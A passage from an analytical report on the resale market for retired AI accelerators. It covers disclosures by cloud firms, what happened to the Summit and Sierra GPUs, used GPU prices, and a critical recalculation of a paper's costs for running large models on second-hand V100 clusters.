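| Sale of a cluster through a broker | The operator, or the broker if it buys the cluster first | The operator, or the broker if it buys the cluster first |
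| Harvesting and sale of parts | Whoever takes the machine apart | Whoever takes the machine apart, until it sells to a dealer |
| Destruction | The operator, which gives up the resale value | Nobody |

An outright sale appeals to an operator because it brings in cash at once and passes the price risk to the buyer, but the operator then has no say in who buys the machines next. An operator worried about where its accelerators end up could consign them and insist on approving each buyer, though it would keep the price risk and probably wait longer for its money. It would still have no control over later resale unless the contract covered it.

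### What Microsoft and Google disclose

In 2020, Microsoft set a target of reusing or recycling 90 percent of its retired cloud hardware by 2025, and it says it met the target a year early. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) reports a rate of 92 percent for the second year in a row and seven Circular Centers. The company reused 3.2 million components in its 2024 fiscal year.

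The percentage sounds like a measure of how much equipment gets a second life, but Microsoft calculates it by weight:

rate = (weight reused + weight recycled × recycling efficiency) ÷ total weight disposed of

Recycling efficiency is the share of material that survives the recycling process. Microsoft doesn't publish the value it uses, which strongly affects how much reuse a given rate implies. If Microsoft reuses or recycles all its retired hardware and recycling recovers 90 percent of the material, a rate of 92 percent means that it reused only 20 percent of the hardware by weight (20 + 80 × 0.9 = 92). If recycling recovers 60 percent, the same rate means that it reused 80 percent.

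Weight is also a poor guide to what happens to accelerators, which make up much of an AI server's value but little of its weight. Microsoft could shred every accelerator with little effect on its rate, because the shredded metal would count as recycled. Microsoft gets its data from the manufacturers and ITAD firms that take the equipment, which must report what they did with each batch. Its system flags unusual figures for staff to check.

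*What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026) reports counts from Google's 2026 environmental report. In 2025 Google harvested more than 7.5 million components from retired data center hardware, mainly for its own new builds, upgrades and repairs. It offers parts for sale only when it has no use for them, and sold 2.6 million that year. Google's figures give some idea of how many parts reach other owners, whereas Microsoft's 3.2 million combines internal reuse with outside sales.

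Google has resold more than 54 million components since 2015. In 2025 it resold about half as many as its average of about 5 million a year over the previous decade. Google may be keeping more parts for itself, which would fit with high demand for computing, or it may have retired fewer machines. Component counts aren't enough to tell which, because a memory stick counts as much as an accelerator.

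Neither company's figures separate accelerators from other parts, so Google's 2.6 million sales could include tens of thousands of accelerators or almost none. Daoud, an ITAD industry analyst who generally praises Google's report, also wants to know how anyone tracks the components once they leave Google's custody.

### What happened to Summit and Sierra

Retired government supercomputers should be easier to trace. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 V100s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. Sierra had 17,280, based on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's description of 4,320 computing nodes with four V100s each. Together, the two machines had 44,928 chips, with about as much 16-bit arithmetic capacity as 5,700 H100s. If the laboratories destroyed the chips, a lot of usable hardware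 never reached a second owner.

The Summit supercomputer was still in demand when it shut down. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) had planned to retire it after five years but kept it running through most of 2024. OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024) explains that Summit was still the fourth-fastest in the country, that many scientists wanted to use it, and that the building had room to keep it another year. The facility gave 108 projects more than 19 million hours of computing time.

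*High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) reports that Summit's last day of operation was November 15, 2024. Staff cut off its power and cooling water, and planned to start removing it in early 2025. The facility also worked with a vendor to shred 42,000 storage drives in 2024. These probably include the more than 32,000 drives from Summit's Alpine storage system described in OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024). The facility shredded the drives even though it rated its data no higher than "moderate" on the federal security scale. The laboratory keeps the money from the scrap metal.

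It is unclear where the V100s went. According to ORNL's *Electronic Stewardship*, the laboratory can pass retired electronics on for reuse to other Department of Energy contractors, nonprofit organizations or a program that supplies computers to schools, or it can send them to certified recyclers. A recycler may resell whatever still works, so even V100s sent to one were not necessarily destroyed.

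Summit's predecessor, Titan, is a discouraging precedent for resale. OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) reports that a recycling company took the machine apart by hand, then shredded its processors and GPUs to recover precious metals. The laboratory kept some parts as spares. Titan's custom packaging made resale difficult, and its GPUs were an old design that had failed unusually often. Summit's V100s were better candidates because they had proved fairly reliable and came in a server that IBM also sold to other customers. The 128-GPU cluster that Cao and colleagues built also shows that people buy used V100s.

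Even less is known about Sierra's chips. LLNL's notice confirms that the machine is retired, but otherwise covers users' files rather than the hardware. LLNL is a nuclear weapons laboratory, so its security rules may require destroying more of the hardware than the technical risk justifies.

Other public machines have been sold or reused. The US government auctioned Cheyenne, a supercomputer built from ordinary Intel processors, for $480,085 without its main storage. Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* estimated that its processors and memory would fetch about $700,000 if the buyer sold them separately. In France, the computing center CRIANN said the servers of its Myria supercomputer, some of which had Nvidia GPUs, would go to other data centers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *France's CRIANN decommissions Myria supercomputer*.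 HPE told ITPro that it had found new users for 98 percent of the equipment from one retired supercomputer and 90 percent from another, though it didn't say whether either had GPUs.

Titan is the only one of these machines whose GPUs are known to have been shredded, and it had special problems. This suggests that destroying working, standard accelerators is fairly unusual, but there are too few machines here to estimate how unusual. Until the laboratories say what they did with the 44,928 V100s from Summit and Sierra, an estimate of the used supply has to allow for all of them or none.

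## Where used accelerators are sold and at what prices

Retired accelerators that are not shredded reach new owners through refurbishers, brokers, matching services or open marketplaces. An A100 can cost under $2,000 from one seller and over $18,000 from another, although every A100 has the same rated arithmetic speed.

### How a sale works

Refurbishers sell from their own stock. Core 4 Solutions, a refurbisher in Minnesota, sells complete racks as well as parts. A typical offer, *AI Computing 80x V100 32GB SXM2 Nvidia GPUs + 200GB Switch*, also includes ten servers. The company gives refurbished hardware a one-year warranty and sends a replacement before the customer returns the faulty part.

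Warranties vary between sellers and often end at the next sale. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) found that Alta Technologies, another reseller, covers most listings for 90 days and also offers end users a three-year warranty. Buyers cannot transfer that warranty or the one-year warranty that the reseller ServerMonkey gives on most servers, so a third owner may have no cover. Nvidia doesn't publish a standard warranty period for its data center accelerators, so a buyer has to ask the company about each unit.

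Testing and a warranty add to the price. Refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, a market guide from the computing company Luxor Technology. Refurbishers don't always publish their prices. Procurri's *NVIDIA DGX A100 Servers available!* offers Nvidia's eight-GPU servers at "a fraction of the cost of new", but buyers have to fill in a form to get the price.

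Brokers work through private contacts. A buyer describes the machine it wants, the broker looks for an owner willing to sell, and usually only the people involved learn the price. Philpot warns that private deals can close well below public prices. Sellers may also refuse to split a lot. In May 2026, resale.info's *Servers NVIDIA DGX A100 320GB* (2026) advertised three of these servers in Berlin, normally sold only together, and gave no price.

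Two companies opened more formal venues in the summer of 2026. Compute Exchange, which already helped customers reserve rented GPUs, launched a matching service for used hardware in July. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a buyer submits a request, and the company finds a suitable supplier and helps with shipping and the transaction. Compute Exchange says requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands, but a request may not lead to a purchase, and a buyer can send the same one to several brokers.

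The other venue, Nodestream's marketplace, opened in August and works more like a shop (Nodestream, 2026). Each listing shows the unit price, quantity, seller's location and delivery time. Buyers who pass identity and export checks secure an order with a deposit, paid by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. Staff at a "deal desk" look for equipment that isn't listed. Nodestream's parent company, Blockware, has a background in brokerage, and the marketplace grew out of a trading desk that reports $330 million in completed hardware deals. Nodestream sells both new and used equipment, so that total doesn't measure the used market.

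Buyers deal directly with sellers on eBay and on forums such as ServeTheHome and Reddit's r/homelabsales. Many of these sales involve only one or a few cards. Buyers often have little information beyond the seller's description and reputation, and have to test at home whether the card works under load.

### The $59.7 million cluster on eBay

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions listed 300 racks of decommissioned equipment on eBay for $59.7 million, including 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD processors (Tom's Hardware, *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*). The A100s together have about as much 16-bit arithmetic capacity as 3,000 H100s.

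ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) lists what is in each rack: four computing servers and three management servers. Every computing server has eight 40 GB A100 SXM modules, two 64-core processors and a terabyte of ordinary memory. With all of this included, the price per accelerator was

$59,700,000 ÷ 9,600 ≈ $6,200

ServerNews also estimates that the A100s account for about $24 million of the price, or $2,500 each, the processors for $3 million and the memory for $1.1 million. These add up to $28.1 million, less than half of Core 4's asking price. The other $31.6 million would have to cover the racks, cooling, power supplies, network cards and the seller's profit. The memory estimate looks too low, since it works out to about $50 for 64 GB of server memory in a year of shortage. Even so, ServerNews thought the total price reasonable.

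The eBay cluster's price looks less attractive next to that of a smaller cluster from the same seller. Core 4 Solutions' *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster* offers 240 A100s with liquid-cooled servers and network equipment for $2.6 million, or about $10,800 per accelerator. Each accelerator has twice the memory of those in the eBay cluster, so the buyer pays $135 per gigabyte of accelerator memory instead of $155. The smaller cluster also comes with a one-year warranty. The eBay cluster was the better deal only for a buyer who valued computing power more than memory.

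It is unclear whether anyone bought the cluster. Eleven people were watching the listing on October 28, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026). The listing ended that day, and PCWPlus.hu could not determine in *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* whether the cluster had sold or the listing had expired. Two days later, Hunt (2026) still described the cluster as for sale in *Core 4 Solutions Lists $59.7 Million Ebay Core 4 Solutions Ai Cluster*, but his article relies on the listing and may have been out of date.

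A sale at the full price seems unlikely. The seller invited offers, and Hunt points out that a buyer would need to check serial numbers, GPU counts, firmware and network hardware before spending so much. The seller also promised free ground shipping, or overnight delivery of all 300 racks for $50. The listing was probably an advertisement meant to start a private negotiation.

ServerNews, PCWPlus.hu and Hunt don't name the former owner either. Few organizations could have run 9,600 of the original 40 GB A100s, so the most likely source is a large cloud or technology company. The racks could also have come from several owners, and Core 4 may have been selling them on consignment.

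### What used accelerators cost

Most published prices are asking prices. IntuitionLabs tried to collect completed sales from eBay, but the site blocked its automated requests. Cao and colleagues made some of the few confirmed purchases, buying V100s for their second-hand cluster at $215 each in May 2024 and $170 each in July.

Prices in the table below are per accelerator, even where a server is included. The March 2026 prices come from Cao and colleagues, and the early 2026 prices come from Philpot. Prices for December 2025, August 2026 and the third quarter of 2026 come from IntuitionLabs. Its third-quarter figures are ranges that Compute Exchange bases on suppliers' quotes and brokers' data.

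| Accelerator | Date | Condition | Kind of price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | March 2026 | Used, bought in bulk | Market price | $60 |
| V100S, 32 GB | August 2026 | Refurbished | Asking price on a forum | $750 to $800 |
| A100, 40 GB | March 2026 | Used | eBay listings | $1,900 |
| A100, 40 GB | August 2026 | Used | eBay prices as reported by a forum user | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| A100, 40 GB | Early 2026 | Refurbished | Dealer's asking price | $7,800 |
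| A100, 40 GB, with server | October 2026 | Used | Asking price on eBay | $6,200 |
| A100, 80 GB | March 2026 | Used | Market price | $5,800 |
| A100, 80 GB | Third quarter of 2026 | Used | Range based on quotes | $7,000 to $9,500 |
| A100, 80 GB, PCIe | Early 2026 | Not stated | Commercial listing | $18,900 |
| H100, SXM | December 2025 | Unused, in its box | Asking price on a forum | $18,000 |
| H100 | March 2026 | Used | Market price | $18,500 |
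| H100, with server | Early 2026 | Used | Typical price of an eight-GPU server | $18,750 to $22,500 |
| H100, PCIe | Third quarter of 2026 | Used | Range based on quotes | $16,000 to $20,000 |
| H100, SXM | Third quarter of 2026 | Used | Range based on quotes | $22,000 to $27,000 |

Memory capacity explains much of the tenfold range in A100 prices. In March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues, the 80 GB version cost three times as much as the 40 GB version. Using two 40 GB chips in place of one 80 GB chip requires a second slot and a fast link between the chips.

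Price also depends on the card's form, since an SXM module needs a special board. A forum user quoted by IntuitionLabs said 40 GB SXM modules sold for as little as $2,500 because most people couldn't use them. A dealer's undated page, *NVIDIA A100 80GB SXM4 GPU for HGX Tensor Core AI GPU*, lists a bare 80 GB module at about $5,000, roughly a quarter of the $18,900 for the PCIe card in the table. Modules sold with the board don't necessarily cost more per chip. Philpot found a used board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or $1,800 per chip, though the buyer would still need a server for it.

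Condition also accounts for part of the price range. A refurbished 40 GB card at $7,800 costs two to four times as much as the used cards that forum users described. Some of the difference pays for testing and a warranty, and some probably pays for buying from a company that can issue a proper invoice and supply several matching cards.

The highest asking prices may also be ones that nobody pays. At $18,900, the 80 GB card costs more than a new 40 GB card, which IntuitionLabs puts at $10,000 to $12,000. Cheap listings sell sooner than overpriced ones, so a survey of listings on any given day will include too many high prices. A buyer willing to shop around and take some risk can more realistically expect to pay $2,000 to $4,000 for the 40 GB version and $5,000 to $9,500 for the 80 GB version.

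A used V100 can cost about ten times as much if it has twice the memory and comes on a card that fits an ordinary slot. Cao and colleagues could buy 16 GB modules for $60, but they needed special boards to use them. In forum posts from 2026, 32 GB cards cost roughly $530 to $1,200.

### A depreciation curve and its test

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to eBay prices for the 16 GB V100 and the 40 GB A100. It is a stretched exponential:

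*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × exp(−(*t* ÷ *τ*)^*β*)

Here *P*₀ is the launch price and *t* is the number of months since launch. The constant *τ* is the age at which the price has fallen to 37 percent of *P*₀. The exponent *β* sets how the monthly percentage loss changes with age. The loss stays constant if *β* is 1 and grows if *β* is higher.

| | V100, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date used | May 2018 | May 2020 |
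| *P*₀ | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| *τ* | 48.3 months | 61.7 months |
| *β* | 2.43 | 4.66 |
| R² (1 is a perfect fit) | 1.000 | 0.9997 |

In March 2026, the V100 was 94 months old by this count and the A100 was 70. The curve then gives

V100: $10,000 × exp(−(94 ÷ 48.3)^2.43) ≈ $64

A100: $12,000 × exp(−(70 ÷ 61.7)^4.66) ≈ $1,980

Both are close to the $60 and $1,900 that Cao and colleagues report. The curve also implies that the A100 would lose about 12 percent of its value in the following month, and that the monthly loss would reach 16 percent by October.

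Prices from other dates, which include the V100 purchases, are a harder test.

| Accelerator | Date | Price on the curve | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | May 2024 | $715 | $215, paid |
| V100, 16 GB | July 2024 | $600 | $170, paid |
| A100, 40 GB | April 2025 | $5,330 | $4,500, asked for a PCIe card |
| A100, 40 GB | August 2026 | $1,000 | $2,000 to $4,000, reported on a forum |
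| A100, 40 GB | October 2026 | $720 | $2,500, estimated by ServerNews |

The curve does not fit A100 prices after March 2026. It predicted that they would fall by almost two-thirds, but they seem to have held steady or risen. By October, the curve is too low by a factor of about three and a half. The reported prices are asking prices and a rough estimate, so real sales may have closed lower, but they would have had to close 71 percent below ServerNews' figure to match the curve.

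The curve becomes implausible further ahead. On the curve, an A100 is worth $27 in December 2027, but Tom's Hardware reported that CoreWeave has a contract to rent out A100s into 2029.

The curve also gives more than three times what Cao and colleagues paid for V100s in 2024. They bought in bulk, and the eBay listings behind the curve may have been for single cards, which could explain the gap. But the $60 they give for March 2026 is a bulk price, so if the earlier points are single-card prices, part of the curve's steep fall comes from switching to bulk prices. Their own purchases suggest a slower decline, from $215 to $60 in 22 months, or about 6 percent a month, compared with about 10 percent a month for the curve over the same period.

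None of this contradicts the near-perfect fit, because such a fit is easy to get with few points. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(ln(*P*₀ ÷ *P*)) = *β* × (ln *t* − ln *τ*)

With the launch price fixed, the curve has only two adjustable numbers, *β* and *τ*, so it can pass exactly through any two falling prices, regardless of what later prices do. Many raw listings could hardly produce an R² of 0.9997, since the price of one type of card can vary twofold on the same forum in the same month. The points are more likely to be few, or averages that hide this variation. The curve is a reasonable summary of the prices it was fitted to, but it cannot predict how far accelerator prices will fall.

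### What moves prices

New generations of accelerators push used prices down because they give owners a reason to sell and buyers an alternative. Nvidia now releases one about every year. In early 2026, Philpot thought used A100s might lose another 10 to 15 percent of their value over the year as companies moved to Blackwell. The curve predicted a much larger drop, and even Philpot's forecast may have been too pessimistic.

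Rising rents push resale prices up, since a buyer can pay more for a chip that will earn more. At the September rents and running costs that Zeoli reports, a rented A100 nets $0.62 to $1.18 an hour. If it is always rented, it earns back the eBay cluster's $6,200 in seven to fourteen months. At the curve's October price of $720, an owner with an empty slot in a suitable server would recover the cost of the chip in four to seven weeks. Cloud companies would start outbidding one another long before the price fell that far.

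H100 prices seem to have followed rents. The unused H100s in the table were offered at $18,000 in December 2025, soon after one-year rents reached their low. By the third quarter of 2026, Compute Exchange was quoting $22,000 to $27,000 for used ones. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because a private seller on a forum often accepts less than a dealer. Used prices could fall if the unsold new servers that The Information reported late in the year lead to lasting discounts.

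The memory shortage of 2026 supports the price of used accelerators, because a tight supply of stacked high-bandwidth memory limits how many new ones Nvidia can make. But the servers that house them also need ordinary memory and storage, which Philpot says rose sharply in price from late 2025 as well. A used server is therefore worth more if its memory is still installed, and is a worse bargain if the buyer has to replace it.

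The rest of the machine can cost more than the chips. Cao and colleagues spent about $32,000 on their 128-GPU cluster in 2024, including roughly $25,600 for V100s. They estimate that the same cluster would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, with only $7,700 of that for the V100s. The V100s lost about 70 percent of their value, while the cost of everything else rose from about $6,400 to $14,300. The cluster's 16 servers hold a total of 4 terabytes of ordinary memory, so the memory shortage probably explains part of the increase. A buyer in 2026 would pay about $60 for each V100 and another $112 for its share of the servers and network.

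The supply of matching boards and servers therefore limits demand for loose SXM modules. If operators sell many modules but scrap the boards, the modules may become very cheap without becoming much easier to use. Chips sold in complete servers are more expensive but more useful.

Export rules can split the market by region. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported server prices of up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the US level. The B300 is one of Nvidia's newest chips, so its markup is a poor guide to the price of an A100 in China. But it shows that buyers who cannot purchase legally may pay several times what others pay, which gives resellers a strong reason to move hardware across borders.

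### Who buys

Philpot names neoclouds as the main buyers. A used server with eight H100s costs $150,000 to $180,000, while a new B300 server costs about $500,000, and a small cloud company may be unable to finance many new ones. Used servers are also available immediately, while new ones can take months to arrive. Other buyers Philpot mentions are smaller enterprises, research institutions and companies in regions where new GPUs are hard to get. Compute Exchange reports requests from AI startups, cloud providers and enterprises. These accounts come from people who do business in the market or write for those who do, and they don't give each type of buyer's share of the market.

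Hobbyists and small laboratories buy single cards and small lots on eBay and online forums. The Information's *GPUs in the Wine Cellar* describes how some technology workers now keep AI computers at home, which makes them likely buyers of used PCIe cards. Resellers also buy accelerators, so the same chip can appear in several listings before it reaches someone who will use it.

Some sellers deal openly with customers whom US rules are meant to exclude. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said he sold to Russians and Iranians. That report concerns B300s, and it is unclear how much such buyers want older chips. They may well settle for A100s when newer ones are too expensive or too hard to get.

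Buyers are easier to notice when they make one large purchase than when they make several small ones. The 1,200 computing servers in the eBay cluster could draw up to 6.5 kilowatts each, or 7.8 megawatts in total before cooling, so only an organization that has a data center or can build one could use them all in one place. Someone buying one server at a time could get several from different sellers, none of whom would see the total.

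## What a buyer can run on retired accelerators

Someone can assemble a machine that runs large models by buying used servers a few at a time. Cao and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a machine, a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that they ran for a year. They estimate that an identical cluster would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, slightly more than one used H100.

### Splitting a model across old chips

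A buyer with 16 GB V100s needs at least nine of them to run the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose weights take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision. The buyer also has to decide how to divide the model among the cards.

Most serving software starts with tensor parallelism, which splits every layer of the model across all the chips. The chips must combine their partial results before any of them can start the next layer. This Llama has 80 layers, and the usual scheme combines results twice in each, or 160 times per token. H100s can do this quickly because their links carry 900 GB per second. V100 links carry a third as much, and on the cluster's boards they connect only four chips.

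Cao and colleagues relied mainly on pipeline parallelism, which divides the model between layers. Each chip holds one or more whole layers, runs them and passes the result to the next chip. The result for one token is only about 16 kilobytes. They estimate that the chips need about 3 GB per second of bandwidth between them, 1 percent of what the V100's links can carry. Their software uses up to 80 stages for the large Llama and moves the data with the servers' CPUs so the GPUs can keep calculating.

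Tensor parallelism also helps the V100 less than the H100. It lets several chips read their slices of the weights at the same time, which helps most when reading memory is the bottleneck. A V100 can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 295 for an H100, so it spends less of its time waiting for memory.

A pipeline doesn't speed up a single answer. Each token has to pass through every stage in turn, so with one user only one chip works at a time. Reading 140 GB of weights at 900 GB per second limits that user to about 6 tokens a second, however many V100s the owner adds. Tensor parallelism across 16 chips would raise the limit to about 100. A pipeline therefore suits an owner with many requests to process at once.

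The reasoning for pipelines is sound, but Cao and colleagues don't report testing both methods on the same V100s, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### How fast the V100s were

The table gives the results in tokens per second. "Long prompts" means 1,259 input tokens and at most 128 output tokens, "long answers" means 199 input tokens and at most 1,024 output tokens, and "chat" is a sample of real conversations. The table compares four V100s with one newer chip on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 16 V100s with eight newer chips on the 70-billion-parameter version.

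| Model and work | V100s | A100, 80 GB | H100 | B200 | V100s needed to match one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 6,998 | 12,451 | 29,343 | 62,651 | 7 |
| 8B, long answers | 254 | 5,919 | 11,506 | 26,037 | 93 |
| 8B, chat | 672 | 4,551 | 9,312 | 43,911 | 27 |
| 70B, long prompts | 189 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 | 91 |
| 70B, long answers | 317 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 | 34 |
| 70B, chat | 440 | 3,402 | 5,265 | 41,857 | 15 |

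An A100 is rated at about two and a half times the arithmetic speed of a V100 and a little over twice the memory bandwidth. Most of the gaps in the last column are much too large to come from these hardware differences alone.

The V100s were probably slow at generating long answers with the small model because the software batched too few requests into each pass through the weights. Four V100s hold 4 GB of that model each and can read it 225 times a second. They produced 254 tokens a second, or about one per pass. An A100 can read the whole model 127 times a second and produced 5,919 tokens a second, or about 47 per pass. The V100s had enough free memory for hundreds of requests of this length, so better software could probably make them much faster.

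The paper doesn't specify which tokens it counts, so the result for long prompts on the large model may reflect inconsistent counting. The A100s' 8,642 tokens a second almost certainly includes the prompts, because otherwise the chips would be processing about 94,000 tokens a second, five times what their rated arithmetic allows. The V100s' 189 may include only the answers. If so, their total is about 2,050 tokens a second, and eight V100s match one A100, much as with the small model.

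The comparison with newer chips has other problems. The B200s ran a much later version of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, than the A100s and H100s did, which probably explains part of the B200s' lead. Cao and colleagues also write that they got the V100 results with their own software, but they credit vLLM in the notes under their tables.

The paper's rates for the full cluster of 128 V100s are exactly 32 times those for four V100s, or 8 times those for 16, so they were probably calculated from the smaller groups instead of measured. That is reasonable if the groups of GPUs work independently. For the small model with long prompts, this method gives 224,000 tokens a second, 3.6 times the rate of a B200. But elsewhere the paper puts the gain from 4 to 128 GPUs at about 7.6 times, which would mean 53,000 tokens a second, less than one B200.

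### What broke in a year

The cluster had 58 incidents in its year of operation, about one every six days. Staff fixed 50 of them with resets. Of those, 32 involved resetting the PCIe connection between a card and its server, and 18 had software causes. To fix the other eight, staff replaced five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

Cao and colleagues divide the eight failures by 128 GPUs and report an annual device failure rate of 6.25 percent. This overstates the risk to the GPUs, since only one failed, a rate of 0.8 percent, which is similar to the rates in newer fleets. About one in six of the cluster's 32 processors failed, well above the reported rate. One year is a short record, but a buyer of old servers should probably worry more about the rest of the machine than about the accelerators.

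The team stress-tested every GPU before installing it and removed the weak ones. It recommends buying 10 percent more cards than the work needs. It doesn't report how many cards failed the first test, which a buyer of untested V100s would want to know.

### How much electricity the V100s use

Cao and colleagues conclude that the V100s can be cheaper to own than new chips where electricity is cheap. That depends on how much power the V100s draw, which the paper doesn't report. Its appendices contain a formula for the data center's energy use, with 20 percent added for cooling and other overhead, but no power measurements.

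The power is possible to work out from the carbon figures. For the small model with long prompts, the V100s' electricity emits 6.65 grams of carbon dioxide per million tokens on a grid that emits 584 grams per kilowatt-hour. Four V100s process 25.2 million tokens an hour, so the power per chip is

(6.65 ÷ 584) × 25.2 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.072 kW

The paper's figures imply that the older GPU draws 72 watts with overhead, or 60 without it, though Nvidia rates it at 300. The result is 72 watts for both models and all three kinds of work, so it must be an assumption, since real power draw would vary with the load. It is also too low, because the two processors in each server could use about 31 watts per GPU, leaving only 29 of the 60 watts for a GPU under load. The paper's figures are much less favorable to newer chips, implying about 400 watts for an A100, 500 for an H100 and 700 for a B200, including overhead.

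The next table recalculates the energy with every chip at its rated power plus 20 percent. The figures are kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

| Model and work | V100, implied by the paper | V100, rated power | A100, rated power | B200, rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 8B, long answers | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 70B, long prompts | 1.7 | 8.5 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
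| 70B, long answers | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

A chip's rated power is close to the most it can draw, so V100s that spend much of their time waiting would use less. At half their rated power, they would still use two and a half times as much energy as the paper implies.

The purchase prices need a correction too. The paper's cost tables include servers and networking for the B200 but only the bare chips for the others. With the rest of the machine included, a V100 costs $172 instead of $60. For the A100, Core 4 Solutions' smaller cluster works out at about $10,800 per chip, and Philpot's used H100 servers at about $20,600. The cost over three years of constant use is then

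cost per million tokens = purchase price ÷ millions of tokens produced + energy per million tokens × electricity price

The results below are in US cents, at the paper's American electricity price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Model and work | V100, reported | V100, recalculated | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 0.17 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| 8B, long answers | 5 | 22 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
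| 70B, long prompts | 26 | 117 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| 70B, long answers | 15 | 70 | 19 | 19 | 27 |

The V100s are still the cheapest choice for long prompts on the small model, but only slightly. At the Chinese industrial price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, they cost about half as much as H100s for that work. For everything else in the table, they cost about four to ten times as much as A100s. If the long-prompt rate for the large model leaves out the prompts, the V100s' cost for that work falls from 117 cents to about 11, slightly below the A100s'. The other results for long answers don't depend on whether that rate includes the prompts.

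Cao and colleagues also argue that V100s could be extremely profitable, because the provider Together AI charges 10 cents per million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 88 cents for a 70-billion-parameter one. After the recalculation, the V100s lose money on long answers from the small model. On long answers from the large one, they earn 18 cents per million tokens before accounting for staff, rent and idle hours. A100s are generally the better purchase for an owner who pays for electricity. V100s make more sense for someone with very cheap power or too little money for anything else.

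### The carbon cost of reuse

Keeping old chips in use avoids the emissions from making new ones, but those are small compared with the emissions from running the chips. Making a B200 and its share of a server emits about 94 kilograms of carbon dioxide, calculated by Cao and colleagues' method. Running a V100 at its rated power on the average American grid emits that much in four weeks, including overhead.

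The paper reports that, for long prompts, the V100s produce about 4 times the emissions per token of current chips with the small model and over 40 times with the large one. At rated power the ratios rise to about 11 and 118, although the second may be much lower if the paper counted tokens inconsistently.

Cao and colleagues' figures don't quite support their recommendation to run old chips on clean electricity for the environmental benefit. On wind power, running the small model with long prompts, the V100s emit 0.11 grams per million tokens even with manufacturing excluded, while a new B200 emits 0.07 with its manufacturing included. Both amounts are tiny. The case for reuse is stronger at a wind farm or dam that would otherwise have to waste some of its output, because using that extra electricity adds almost no emissions.

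### A leading open-weight model on old chips

The Llama models in these tests date from 2024. One of the most capable models that anyone can download in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the files). The memory it needs is

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro alone take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, as 问舟 (2026) calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Using 4 bits should reduce accuracy only slightly, because Moonshot made the model by further training its predecessor, K3, and according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, K3 learned to work with 4-bit weights during its training.

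The real files are somewhat larger, because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of numbers and some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per number. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives 1.56 terabytes for K3, and K3.1 Pro should be about the same. Adding 20 percent for working memory brings the total to 1.87 terabytes. The table rounds up to whole servers of eight chips and uses the prices above, plus the asking price of the big eBay cluster for the 40 GB A100. The power figures are for servers at full load and exclude cooling. The V100 figures are based on Nvidia's own eight-V100 server, which is rated at 3.5 kilowatts.

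| Chip | Number needed | Servers | Power | Price with servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 120 | 15 | 53 kW | $21,000 |
| A100, 40 GB | 48 | 6 | 39 kW | $298,000 |
| A100, 80 GB | 24 | 3 | 20 kW | $260,000 |

The V100s are very cheap, but they are the least likely to work well. K3 has 93 layers of about 17 GB each, so a single layer doesn't fit on a 16 GB card. The owner would have to split individual layers across cards as well, and would lose some of the advantage of a pipeline. Much of each layer consists of separate experts, which could go on different cards, but Cao and colleagues did not study that method. The V100s would also draw more than the 48 kilowatts that a typical large American house connection can supply. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost about $55,000 a year, more than twice their purchase price.

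The 80 GB A100s are a more realistic choice. Hyperstack recommends 32 cards with 80 GB each, because 16 are too few and its way of splitting the layers works only with certain numbers of cards. The four servers needed for 32 cards cost about $346,000.

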